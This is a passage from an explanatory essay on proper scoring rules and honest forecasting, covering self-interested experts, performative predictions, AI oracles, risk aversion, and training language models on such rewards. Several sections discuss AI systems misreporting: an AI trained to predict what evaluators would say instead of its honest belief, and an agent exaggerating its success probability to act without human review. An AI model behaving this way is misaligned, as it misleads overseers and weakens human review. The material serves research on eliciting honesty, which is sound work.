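Many memos contain no probabilities at all. They simply say that the product will pass. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, count such an answer as honest if the speaker thinks it more likely than any alternative. When the principal can check the answers, paying for correct ones rewards this kind of honesty. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who does best to make the call he thinks most likely if an infallible video review will check it. (They also cite a proof by Heinrich that no score can elicit the most likely value, but that proof concerns continuous quantities, not a short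 list of answers.)

As with the rule that pays 1 for naming the likelier result, the director doesn't learn how confident the expert is. With three possible answers, the expert may even think his honest answer is probably wrong. If he thinks there is a 40% chance that the product is sound, a 30% chance that the battery is bad and a 30% chance that the casing is bad, his best guess is "sound". But if the director asked him only whether the product was faulty, he would honestly say yes. A full set of probabilities would answer both questions.

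Friedl and colleagues focus mainly on what an AI system knows but its developers can't check. They assume that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, and that the developers can reward answers based only on what they observe. They also assume that the training method doesn't favor one system over another if both perform equally well in every training situation.

Suppose human engineers label pieces of code as correct or faulty, and never make a mistake during training. An AI that honestly gives its best guess earns the highest reward, but so does one that predicts what the engineers would say. Their answers differ only later, when a bug is too subtle for the engineers to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an AI that predicts the engineers' answers even if all the feedback was correct. If the engineers make predictable mistakes during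 training, every AI that performs optimally predicts their answers instead of honestly giving its best guess.

The theorem shows that behaviour and rewards alone can't guarantee an honest AI under these assumptions. It doesn't rule out an honest AI, and it doesn't cover methods that could inspect the AI's beliefs or that favour honest systems for some other reason.

Scoring rules are designed for an expert who wants a high score, and his reward for each report is based on something the principal later observes. Friedl and colleagues instead want an AI to keep answering honestly when nobody rewards it and nobody can check. Their AI also makes a single assertion, while a proper scoring rule normally grades a full set of probabilities.

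Asking for probabilities wouldn't solve their problem, though, if the principal could score them only against an evaluator's opinion, because a proper score would then reward the expert for predicting that opinion. ElicitationGPT has the same limitation, since it guarantees that students do best by reporting what they believe the instructor's review will contain. A student who finds a mistake in a proof but is sure the instructor missed it will score higher by calling the proof correct.

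## Experts who care about the decision or can change the outcome

The basic theory assumes that the expert cares only about his score and that his report can't affect the event he forecasts. Either assumption can fail without the other. A consultant with shares in a supplier may want the director to launch the product, although nothing he says will change how many people buy it. A newspaper that forecasts a bank run may not care whether the bank survives, but its readers may withdraw their money because of the forecast.

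### Paying the expert back

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier imagines a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. He is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she rents it. Suppose the hall costs $4,000 and rain in the park would cost her $10,000, so she rents the hall if the chance of rain is at least 40%. She pays the forecaster $1,000 a point under the Brier rule, his kickback is $200, and he believes the chance of rain is 30%:

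| He reports | She chooses | Expected score | Total with kickback | Total if she also pays $200 for choosing the park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Park | $580 | $580 | $780 |
| 40% | Hall | $560 | $760 | $760 |

Without the extra payment, the expert exaggerates, and the mayor spends $4,000 on a hall when the park would have cost her $3,000 on average. The extra $200 replaces the kickback he loses by being honest. He then gets $200 whatever she decides, so only the Brier score affects what he reports.

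Boutilier calls such a payment a compensation rule and proves that every proper one has the form

C(r, ω) = S(r, ω) − b(a, ω).

Here S is an ordinary proper score, a is the decision that the report r leads to, and b(a, ω) is the expert's private gain from that decision if ω happens. His total, C + b, equals S. (Paying him $200 for the park has the same effect as adding $200 to every score and deducting $200 for the hall.) The private gain may also depend on the outcome, as in Boutilier's other example of a division head who gains influence if the company develops a new product but loses power if the product fails. The company would have to set a separate deduction for each case.

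The mayor could save money by deducting $200 if she rents the hall and paying nothing extra if she rents the park. But if she also cut the Brier payment to $100 a point, he would earn at most $100 in total from an honest report. If he expected her to rent the hall without his advice, he would do better to say nothing and collect his $200. To make sure he takes part whatever he expects her to do without him, she must let him earn at least as much from honesty as from his favourite decision. This costs little if his interests are small or mostly match hers.

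The mayor's choice of venue doesn't affect the weather, so she can use an ordinary proper score. Our director sees only the outcome of the action she takes, so she would have to base the deduction on a decision scoring rule. She has good reason to make the deduction, because the simple rule may not outweigh the expert's private gain from a launch. In the worked case, where the test has a 60% chance of passing, an expert who wrongly recommended a launch after every fail lost only $9.60 on average across passes and fails. That is $24 per fail, so any private gain of more than $24 from a launch would outweigh the loss.

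### When the principal knows his interests only roughly

The expert doesn't need to know in advance how the principal will decide. The principal can announce the score S and promise to deduct from it whatever the expert privately gains from her decision. But she does need to know that gain, and deducting her average guess won't generally make him honest.

Suppose the mayor knows only that the kickback is between $150 and $250, and pays him $200 if she chooses the park. If the kickback is $250, he still gains $50 when she rents the hall. Overstating the chance of rain by d costs him $2,000 × d², so he is willing to exaggerate by up to 16 percentage points. He will talk her into renting the hall whenever he thinks the chance of rain is between about 24% and 40%. At worst, this costs her about $1,580. If the kickback is $150, he has a similar incentive to understate the chance of rain.

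Boutilier shows that if the principal knows each of the expert's private gains to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. The worst case arises when the principal overestimates the expert's gain from one decision by δ and underestimates the gain from another by δ. If the principal always uses the same point in the range, such as the midpoint, the limit is δ.

The mayor's loss is also limited, because a lie matters only if it changes her decision, and a small lie can do that only when she is nearly indifferent. If she quadruples the Brier payment, the largest exaggeration and her largest loss both halve. A score whose curve bends sharply only around 40% would be cheaper.

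Compensation is harder to arrange in a market. An expert who reports early doesn't know which decision the final forecast will lead to, so he may report whatever earns him the most compensation, expecting a later trader to change the decision.

### A report that also wins approval

Sometimes the principal can't adjust the payment. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) returns to the AI agent from *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, whose reported chance of success also determines whether it may act without human review. Training has already fixed the agent's reward for accuracy, so the principal anticipates that the agent will exaggerate and sets her approval rule to allow for it.

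Suppose a success is worth 10 to her, a failure 0 and a human-reviewed result 7. She should let the agent act alone if its chance of success is above 70%. Lovén and Tarkoma use the squared-error form of the Brier rule, in which misreporting by d worsens the expected score by d², half as much as in the reward form used earlier. Approval is worth 0.04 to the agent on the squared-error scale.

If the principal approves every report of at least 70%, an agent that believes 51% will claim 70%, because the lie costs 0.19² ≈ 0.036. Every agent with a chance above 50% gets through. She should instead set the bar at 90%, because raising a report from 70% to 90% costs 0.2² = 0.04, exactly what approval is worth:

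| Agent's belief | Cost of claiming 90% | It reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1600 | 50% | Refused |
| 65% | 0.0625 | 65% | Refused |
| 75% | 0.0225 | 90% | Approved |
| 85% | 0.0025 | 90% | Approved |
| 95% | none needed | 95% | Approved |

The principal approves exactly the agents she would if she could read their beliefs. Lovén and Tarkoma call the bar the reserve report and prove that every strictly proper score has one that works, as long as approval isn't worth too much. Under the logarithmic rule, the bar for the same approval value of 0.04 would be about 82%. The principal needs to know what approval is worth to the agents, but not how common good and bad agents are. If approval is really worth 0.05, a bar of 90% lets in agents with a chance above about 68%. If it is worth 0.03, the same bar keeps out some with chances of up to about 73%.

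A softer rule can't make the reports honest and still sort the agents. If the principal approved each agent with a probability equal to its report, every agent would exaggerate by about two percentage points. She could correct for that, but an agent with a 50% chance would still win approval about half the time. She can sort the agents without a sharp cutoff, though, by raising the probability of approval steadily from 0% for a report of 80% to 100% for a report of 90%. Lovén and Tarkoma show that no gentler slope sorts the agents perfectly in this example, but that the principal loses very little with a slightly gentler one.

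### What the approval bar costs

This method works only if approval is worth no more than 0.09 to the agent, because reports can't exceed 100% and an agent that exaggerates from 70% to 100% lowers its expected score by 0.3² = 0.09. If approval were worth 0.16, an agent with a chance of just over 60% would claim certainty. The principal could then approve only reports of 100%, and only 56% of the time, which would reduce the expected worth of approval to 0.09. She would still refuse every agent below 70%, but she would also refuse 44% of those above it. If she can influence the training, she would do better to double the weight on accuracy. Approval would then be worth only 0.08 relative to accuracy, and a bar of about 98% would work. The logarithmic rule has no such limit, since the expected penalty for falsely claiming certainty is infinite.

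The principal also gives up accurate reports. Every agent who believes the chance of success is between 70% and 90% now reports 90%, so she can't tell a fairly risky task from a fairly safe one. If these beliefs are well calibrated and spread evenly over that range, only about 80% of the tasks reported at exactly 90% will succeed. Lovén and Tarkoma warn that this matters if a doctor acts on the number, an insurer prices it into a premium, or someone averages it with other forecasts. It doesn't matter if the principal uses the number only to grant permission.

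She could get honest reports and the same decisions by setting the bar at 70% and charging 0.04 for each approval. The charge is Boutilier's deduction, and Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any honest scheme must include a charge of exactly this size. A principal who cannot collect the charge can set the bar at 90% instead.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

An expert with no interest in the decision can still have a reason to mislead if his forecast affects the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a report a fixed point if it matches what the expert believes once he has made it. In their bank-run example, a newspaper's AI announces a chance r of a run, and the true chance then becomes

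r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

Three forecasts are accurate if the newspaper prints them: 10%, 60% and 90%. But under the Brier rule, the AI gets its best expected score by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the true chance to 94.6%. Its expected score is then 0.892, compared with 0.82 for an accurate forecast of 10% or 90%.

The problem doesn't depend on panic or on having several fixed points. Suppose the director publishes her expert's forecast that a product will succeed, and shops order more of it when the forecast is higher. If he reports r, the true chance is 0.64 + 0.2r. The only accurate report is 80%:

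| He reports | True chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.680 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.692 |
| 100% | 84% | 0.680 |

His best report is 90%, eight points above the true chance. The cause is the same convex curve that gives an expert a reason to recommend predictable actions. A small exaggeration makes success more certain, which raises his expected score roughly in proportion to the exaggeration, while the penalty for inaccuracy grows only with its square. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper score. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never accurate, apart from forecasts that rule out an outcome.

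They also limit the damage. Let L be the most that the true chance can move for each point that the report moves, here 0.2. Under the Brier rule for a yes-or-no event, the best report differs from the true chance by at most L times its distance from 50%. In the example this is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, exactly the error in the table. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear effects, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10. (This is the square root of the summed squared errors.)

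For a yes-or-no event, a different proper score can shrink the error, built as before from a curve's tangents but with a curve whose slope at r is e^(Kr). The best report is at most L/K from the true chance. With K = 20, our expert reports 81.25% and the true chance is 80.25%. But the penalty for a small error near 67% is about 28 times the penalty for the same error near 50%. If L were 0.5, the same accuracy would require a ratio of more than 4,000. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially in this way, and that with three or more outcomes no score can make the error arbitrarily small. Even when all reports are nearly accurate, the expert may prefer one fixed point to another.

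The principal can avoid this incentive if she trains an AI forecaster and treats the outcomes as given at each step, so that the forecaster gets no credit for moving them. If our forecaster starts at 50%, the product has a 74% chance of success, so the forecaster learns to say 74%, which raises the chance to 78.8%, and so on towards 80%. In the bank-run example, the forecast settles at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. The forecast ends up accurate, but whether a run is likely depends on where training began.

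### Asking what follows from each response

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij give an example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If a forecaster says that a large Covid outbreak is likely, the authorities impose social distancing and prevent it. If he says it is unlikely, they do nothing and the outbreak happens. He can still correctly forecast a small outbreak with distancing and a large one without it, because his forecast affects the outbreak only through the authorities' response.

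A conditional forecast has a correct answer again, but the forecaster can still score better by steering the authorities towards a more predictable response. Hudson's contest between two experts is one remedy. For a single expert, Boeken and colleagues propose removing the part of his score that comes from luck and predictability, and scoring him by an estimate of the error that remains.

To estimate the expert's squared error for yes-or-no outcomes, the principal needs to see at least two results of each action she takes after the same forecast. Suppose an action succeeds in six of ten trials after a forecast of 50%. The squared gap between forecast and frequency is 0.1² = 0.01. She subtracts 0.6 × 0.4 / 9 ≈ 0.027 for the squared gap expected from chance alone and gets an estimate of −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but on average the estimates equal the expert's true squared error.

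He no longer gains by steering her towards predictable actions, because an accurate forecast has an expected error of zero for every action. But he also loses nothing by steering her, as long as his forecast for the action she takes is accurate. The method also requires repetition, so a hospital could use it for a common treatment, but our director can't use it because she can launch her product only once.

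### Forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes scoring a forecast only if nobody reads it before the outcome. An oracle here is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Occasionally, at random, the principal's system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper score. Otherwise, it shuts the oracle down with no reward before anyone reads the answer. The oracle can't increase its reward by influencing readers, so it forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

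A forecast that is correct if nobody reads it may be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw the forecast, each company's profit became 70% of what it would have been otherwise plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6, a forecast of 6 is correct while hidden, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast for that company would have to be 10.5 to come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

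The difference can be useful when a principal asks what will go wrong if nobody intervenes, because she wants a warning early enough to prevent the harm. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions on future risks. The method is less useful for choosing between actions. If the director delays whenever she can't read the report, the oracle gets no reward for an accurate forecast about launching. To learn about a launch, she must sometimes launch without reading the forecast, which brings back the drawback of choosing at random. Armstrong and O'Rorke similarly say that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden.

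The automatic scorer must also be safe from manipulation, as discussed earlier for experts who influence their own evaluators. And after hiding an answer, the principal must not ask a second oracle the same question and read its reply, because the first oracle could anticipate this and forecast what would happen once the principal had read that reply.

Armstrong and O'Rorke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of harmless answers. People do read its answer, so it still has some influence, and it suits questions whose best answer doesn't change when people hear it. Because the list is short, the principal gives up most of the detail she could have had.

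*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* has the system plan as if the erasures happened, so no one has to actually hide its answers. Similarly, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI for probabilities on the assumption that someone will delete its output immediately. But if that assumption contradicts the AI's training data, the probability it should give is undefined, and almost any answer might look valid. Because no answers are actually erased, the principal also has no outcomes from unread answers to check the forecasts against.

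### Removing the motive

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a forecaster that is meant to have no incentive to use its influence. They would train it only to explain a fixed set of data, and the effects of its published answers would never feed back into its training. The forecaster could predict those effects, but training would never have rewarded it for producing them. A separate check would withhold an answer if the forecaster predicted that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm by too much.

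Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous forecaster. The main assumptions are that causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and that very few of the possible forecasters make them. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. They also don't supply a finished method for preparing the data, which has to separate facts from things people merely said.

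A forecast can also do harm when the forecaster has no motive to influence the outcome. A newspaper could print a disinterested AI's forecast that a bank run is 90% likely, and the forecast could be right and still cause the run. The check would have to stop such a forecast.

### Scoring a proxy instead of the outcome

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) lets the principal act on the experts' forecasts and always take the action that looks best. She scores the experts against something she already knows, such as a private test result, instead of the outcome of her decision. Her decision doesn't affect their scores, so they gain nothing by steering it.

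In the model, two actions may each succeed or fail, and everyone, including the principal, has a private signal about one of them. Each signal is correct with probability two-thirds. The experts forecast, under a market scoring rule, whether the principal's signal is favourable. The principal then combines the final forecast with her own signal and chooses an action.

Suppose an action starts with an even chance of success and an expert gets a favourable signal about it. He now thinks it has a 2/3 chance of success. The chance that the principal's signal about the same action is favourable is

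2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9,

so he should report about 56%. (The paper's worked example prints 0.67, which is the chance that the action succeeds.) She can convert his report back by multiplying it by three and subtracting one.

Scoring a proxy weakens his incentive to report accurately. Under this conversion, if he misstates the chance of success by nine points, his forecast of the signal is wrong by only three, and his expected Brier loss from the error is a ninth of what it would be if she scored the outcome itself. The noisier her signal, the more she has to raise the stakes to keep the same incentive.

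Wang and Pfeiffer tested the scheme on three simple learning programs, with another learning program as the principal. The forecasts stabilized after about five million rounds, and the principal's decisions were then as good as those of an ideal decision-maker who could see every signal.

A principal with no signal of her own can pay an adviser a share of her profit to reveal his signal, then ask the other experts to forecast it. The adviser must not make forecasts himself or collude with those experts. Alternatively, she can collect signals from two people and reward them for agreeing. She needs their answers to several similar questions, so that she can penalise people who agree only because they give the same answer to every question. This second method doesn't require her to observe any outcome.

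Our director already has a suitable proxy in the reliability test, if the expert can't influence it. She can learn what he knows about the product's reliability from his forecast of a pass, and she can pay him before the launch. Demand has no effect on the test, so she would need another proxy to learn what he knows about that, such as a confidential survey of customers. A proxy also doesn't make him indifferent to her decision. If he owned shares in the supplier, he would still have a reason to overstate the chance of a pass, and she would also have to reduce his payment by his gain from a launch.

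## How human experts respond to scoring rules

The theory assumes that experts report whatever earns them the most on average. Real people often accept a lower average payment to avoid risk, and many can't work out which report would earn them the most.

### Hedging a forecast

Suppose the director pays the expert for his forecast of the reliability test under the Brier rule, with payments from nothing to $2,000. He believes the product has a 70% chance of passing. He is also risk-averse: the value he puts on a payment rises with its square root, so an even chance of $1,000 or nothing is worth only $250 to him. The last column shows the guaranteed payment he would find as good as each gamble:

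| He reports | If it passes | If it fails | Average | Worth to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 65% | $1,755 | $1,155 | $1,575 | $1,562 |
| 70% | $1,820 | $1,020 | $1,580 | $1,556 |
| 80% | $1,920 | $720 | $1,560 | $1,499 |

A risk-averse forecaster can do best by reporting a probability of about 65% when he believes the true figure is higher. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) proves that this happens under all the standard proper scores. When there are two possible outcomes, he moves his report towards 50% but never past it, and he moves it further the more risk-averse he is.

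They give an exact formula for the logarithmic rule when the forecaster's utility for x dollars is −e^(−αx), where α measures his risk aversion. If the rule pays b dollars a point, he reports his true log-odds divided by 1 + αb. With αb = 1, a forecaster who believes 90% reports 75%. Cutting the stakes to a tenth raises his report to 88%. But smaller stakes don't help with the square-root expert, who would report 65% at any scale.

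### Hedging a recommendation

A share of the profit exposes the director to more risk than a forecast payment, because its value depends on the profit as well as the test. If he follows his original plan, he expects a 49% chance of a large profit, a 38% chance of a modest one and a 13% chance of none. A share that also paid $1,580 on average would pay $2,324, $1,162 or nothing in those three cases, and because of the risk it would be worth only about $1,340 to him. He could remove all the risk from the forecast payment by reporting 50%, but no report can make the profit certain.

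However, he can reduce the risk by recommending a safer action, which costs the director far more than a shaded forecast does. For example, the safe version of the product is certain to make a modest profit, while the risky one now has a 70% chance of a large profit and a 30% chance of none. The risky version is worth 0.7 to the director and the safe one 0.5, but the expert compares 0.7 × √1 = 0.70 with √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and recommends the safe one. His advice costs her $2 million on average, and he would give the same advice if his share were smaller.

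### Correcting for risk aversion

If the director knows the expert's utility function, she can apply its inverse to his payments. Winkler proposed this in 1969, according to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015). For the square-root expert, she divides each payment by the maximum, squares the result, and pays him that fraction of the maximum. His honest forecast then pays $1,656 after a pass and $520 after a fail, and he has no reason to misstate it. If she made the same change to his share of the profit, a modest profit would pay him a quarter as much as a large one, and he would recommend the risky version.

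Adjusting the payments based on a wrong guess about his utility can do more harm than not adjusting them. If he is actually risk-neutral, the squared payments give him an expected $1,315 for an honest forecast and $1,400 for claiming that the product is certain to pass.

Even the right utility function may not be enough, because many people also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones. Carvalho proves that such people still misreport under a rule fitted to their utility. They report the weights they use for decisions instead of their beliefs. One common formula for the weight on the better result is

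w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.6, an expert who believes 70% reports 53%.

The director can't always correct such reports afterwards, even if she works out his weights by testing him on events with known probabilities. With this γ and the Brier rule, he reports exactly 50% for every belief between about 34% and 66%, so she can't tell which of them he holds. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2018), in *On proper scoring rules and cumulative prospect theory*, show that she can avoid this problem by adding a fixed bonus for one result, large enough that this result pays more whatever he reports. With a $2,000 bonus for a pass, he would report 42% if he believed 50% and 47% if he believed 60%, and she could look up the belief behind each report.

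*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) avoids the need to know the expert's utility by paying him in chances of winning a fixed prize. If he believes the product has a 70% chance of passing and says so, he gets a 91% chance of the prize if it passes and 51% if it fails, or 79% overall. He prefers a higher chance of the prize however much he dislikes risk, so he does best by forecasting honestly. The director could pay for a recommendation in the same way, with a 100% chance of the prize after a large profit, 50% after a modest one and none otherwise.

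This requires him to combine his uncertainty about the product with the chances in the lottery. Healy notes that people generally do this badly, although experiments with scoring rules have been an exception. A price list for a probability avoids the problem because he only has to choose the better option in each row. But a price list for an average still requires him to combine the two, so the director would face the same problem if she wanted to learn the expected utility of a launch.

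*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes every proper rule for an expert with exponential utility and a known degree of risk aversion, θ. A rule is proper if and only if replacing each payment s with e^(−θs) gives the tangents to a positive concave curve. The curve is concave, rather than convex as in the earlier theorem, because the expert prefers smaller values of e^(−θs). The paper also finds that, apart from some extra freedom when the expert claims certainty, the only rules proper for every θ either ignore his report or pay a fixed bonus if the result he called likelier occurs. A director who knows nothing about the expert's risk aversion therefore can't use ordinary payments to learn exact probabilities, but she can still use lotteries.

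### Does explaining the incentives help?

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarised rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. They told each student the chance that a computer had picked a red urn, such as eight in ten, and asked for the probability of red. The student only had to repeat the number. The prize was $8, and the instructions told everyone that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning. Each group had about 60 students:

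| What else the students saw | False reports | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for each answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Nothing | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The students who saw the chances of winning tended to move their answers towards 50%. If the chance of red was 80%, saying 70% instead lowered the chance of winning after red from 96% to 91%, but raised it after blue from 36% to 51%. The overall chance of winning fell only from 84% to 83%. One student stuck mostly to 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning with either urn. Measured risk aversion didn't predict which students would move towards 50%.

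Another group started without the details but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known study of gender and competition. When participants did not have the details, the results confirmed that men were more overconfident than women and that this helped explain why more men chose to compete. Both findings disappeared when participants had the details.

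*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards 50%, but only by reanalysing the original study's data. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned a new test with 140 people but got only eight participants.

Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, got a different result. When a jar held 12 red balls out of 20, 96.6% of people working alone under the binarised rule correctly reported 60%, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no details of the payments. On a fair coin toss, the figures were 84.8% and 93.7%. Healy and Kagel also tested an improper rule, under which claiming certainty about the jar gave the best chance of winning, and 89.8% still gave the true answer.

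They also had people work in pairs, whose chat messages showed few attempts to manipulate the score and a great deal of confusion. When the pairs had to revise a probability after seeing two draws from a jar, at least 93% of their answers were wrong under every payment method.

Healy and Kagel say that their study isn't an exact replication. For example, people typed their answers instead of clicking on a slider, which may have prevented some careless errors. Burdea and Woon, who studied online experiments, suggest that the quality of answers may depend less on the formal incentives than on whether people understand the task and think hard about it.

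The director would do well to tell her expert that honesty pays best, and to put the formula in the instructions but not on the form where he enters his forecast. Healy and Kagel recommend much the same. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) points out that she can honestly say this only if it is true, so she still needs a proper rule. But a consultant with thousands of dollars at stake may study the formula more closely than a student playing for $8.

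### Experiments with decisions

In these experiments, nobody acted on the forecasts. Far fewer studies involve decisions. The ones below used markets, and none paid an individual adviser for a recommendation, so they don't show whether people would respond to a decision scoring rule as the theory predicts.

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, told online participants how many of the 100 balls in each of two urns were black, either 32 or 68. The participants traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn, and the principal then drew from one urn and cancelled the bets on the other. Participants manipulated the prices only when the principal's choice closely followed them and there was no second trader.

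Teschner and colleagues found no evidence that making decisions partly at random, the theoretical remedy, reduced manipulation, and doing so led to more wrong decisions. But their participants worked for only about 15 minutes, for about $2.50 each, so they had little time to discover a profitable manipulation.

ElKashef (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, ran laboratory markets in which each trader had only part of the information. The markets combined what the traders knew, and how well depended on whether the decision rule gave the right incentives. ElKashef knew of only two earlier experimental studies, including the one by Teschner and colleagues.

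The principal's own behaviour also matters. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found that managers made too little use of market prices when manipulators were trading. Suspecting manipulation led managers to make worse decisions even when no one was manipulating the market.

Paying people for forecasts may also change their other decisions. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* cites an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox in which paying players to forecast changed how they played a repeated game. If a director adds a forecast payment to an adviser's share, the adviser's recommendations may therefore change too.

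### Paying for the work of finding out

A proper score makes it worthwhile to report what one knows, but it may not pay enough to cover the cost of learning more. The return on new information depends on how sharply the curve of honest expected scores bends. If the expert's belief is p and the curve is G, a small piece of information raises his expected payment by about

½ G″(p) × (the variance of the change in his belief).

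For the Brier rule this is exact. Suppose the expert initially considers every probability of a pass equally likely. He can test prototypes one at a time for $18 each, and the director pays him up to $2,000 for his forecast, as before. After n tests, one more raises his expected payment by 2,000 × p(1 − p) / (n + 3)² dollars, where p is his current probability that the next prototype passes. The first test is worth $56 and the second $28. A third is worth $20 if the first two results differ, so he runs it, but only $15 if they agree, so he stops.

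This is based on a 2021 model by Neyman and others, one of many that Liu and Saona review. The gain falls with the square of the number of tests, so the director has to pay about four times as much to get twice as many tests. The same relation holds for squared-error payments in Osband's 1989 model, where each additional unit of precision costs the forecaster the same amount. In a 2023 model by Hartline and others, the expert has several tasks with different costs, and the score also affects which ones he chooses to work on.

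A different curve can give a stronger incentive for the same maximum payment. Take the engineer's memo that will move the expert from 70% to either 90% or 50%, with equal chances. With a maximum payment of $2,000, the Brier rule makes reading it worth $80. The director could instead offer him a choice of two bets:

| | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on a pass | $2,000 | nothing |
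| Bet on a fail | $1,143 | $2,000 |

Both bets pay $1,400 on average if the probability is 70%. Reading the memo first lets him choose the better bet, which raises his average payment to $1,686, so he will read it if doing so costs him less than $286. This is the V-shaped rule that Li, Hartline and colleagues found to be best for a risk-neutral expert. It gives the expert a stronger incentive, but the director learns only whether the expert's probability is above or below 70%.

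Liu and Saona prove that a pair of bets is still best for a risk-averse expert with exponential utility, but the payments have to change. For example, an expert who values an even chance of $1,000 or nothing at $380 would pay only $162 for the memo with the bets in the table, because the bet on a fail already gives him a fairly safe payment without it. The best rule cuts the $1,143 payment to $681, and he would then pay up to $375 for the memo. This is more than a risk-neutral expert would pay, because the memo also reduces his risk. The director needs to know the expert's starting belief and risk aversion, but not what the memo might reveal.

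### How accurate are professionals?

An expert can work hard, report honestly and still be badly calibrated. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) analysed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies. The experts estimated quantities from their own fields that the researchers could check against the true values. For each quantity, an expert gave a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

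Across the studies, the true values fell too often at the extremes of the experts' distributions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts each gave 90% ranges for 16 questions. If the experts had been well calibrated, about 32 of the 320 ranges would have missed the true value, but 128 did. Differences between the questions accounted for 55% of the variation in where the true values fell in the experts' distributions, and differences between the experts accounted for less than 2%. The experts often made the same mistakes, so adding another expert would have protected against error less than it seemed.

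These ranges were too narrow, whereas risk aversion and the bias that Danz and colleagues found push forecasts towards 50%. A principal who made every forecast more extreme could therefore make an overconfident expert's forecasts worse. Professionals may also have strategic reasons to misreport. Carvalho cites Nakazono's study of the committee that sets US interest rates, which found that governors tended to forecast close to the previous consensus and other members far from it.

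The studies in Nane and Cooke's data used Cooke's Classical Model, which tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who are well calibrated and informative. Our director could do something similar by asking her expert about the firm's earlier products. She can't use his average Brier score instead, because it doesn't measure calibration alone. In one of Nane and Cooke's examples, two forecasters each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, spread evenly over 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains after 1% of the forecasts below 50% and 99% of those above 50%. The second still has the better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34, where lower is better.

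Nane and Cooke regard this as a fault in the score, but which forecaster is more useful depends on the decision. A person who carries an umbrella whenever the stated chance of rain is above 50% would be right 99% of the time with the second forecaster and 75% with the first. If she carried it whenever the stated chance was above 10%, she would carry it on 400 days when the second forecaster gave a chance between 15% and 45%, and it would rain on only four of them.

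## Training language models with these scores

Developers can train a language model with the same formulas a principal would use to pay an expert. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a question and a program gives each one a score, called a reward. The program then adjusts the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

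A consultant can work out from his contract which report will earn him the most. But training can change a model's responses even if the model has never been shown the scoring formula and isn't trying to maximize its reward, because training reinforces whichever responses happened to score well. A proper score gives honest responses the highest expected reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce them.

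### From a reward to a forecast

Suppose a model forecasts the reliability tests of many similar products, of which 70% pass. For each test it tries forecasts of 50%, 70% and 90%, and the reward is minus the squared error. Training pushes each forecast up or down according to its reward minus the average reward of the three:

| Forecast | Push after a pass | Push after a fail | Average push | Average push with rescaling |
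|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.013 | −0.59 |
| 70% | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.22 |
| 90% | +0.107 | −0.293 | −0.013 | +0.36 |

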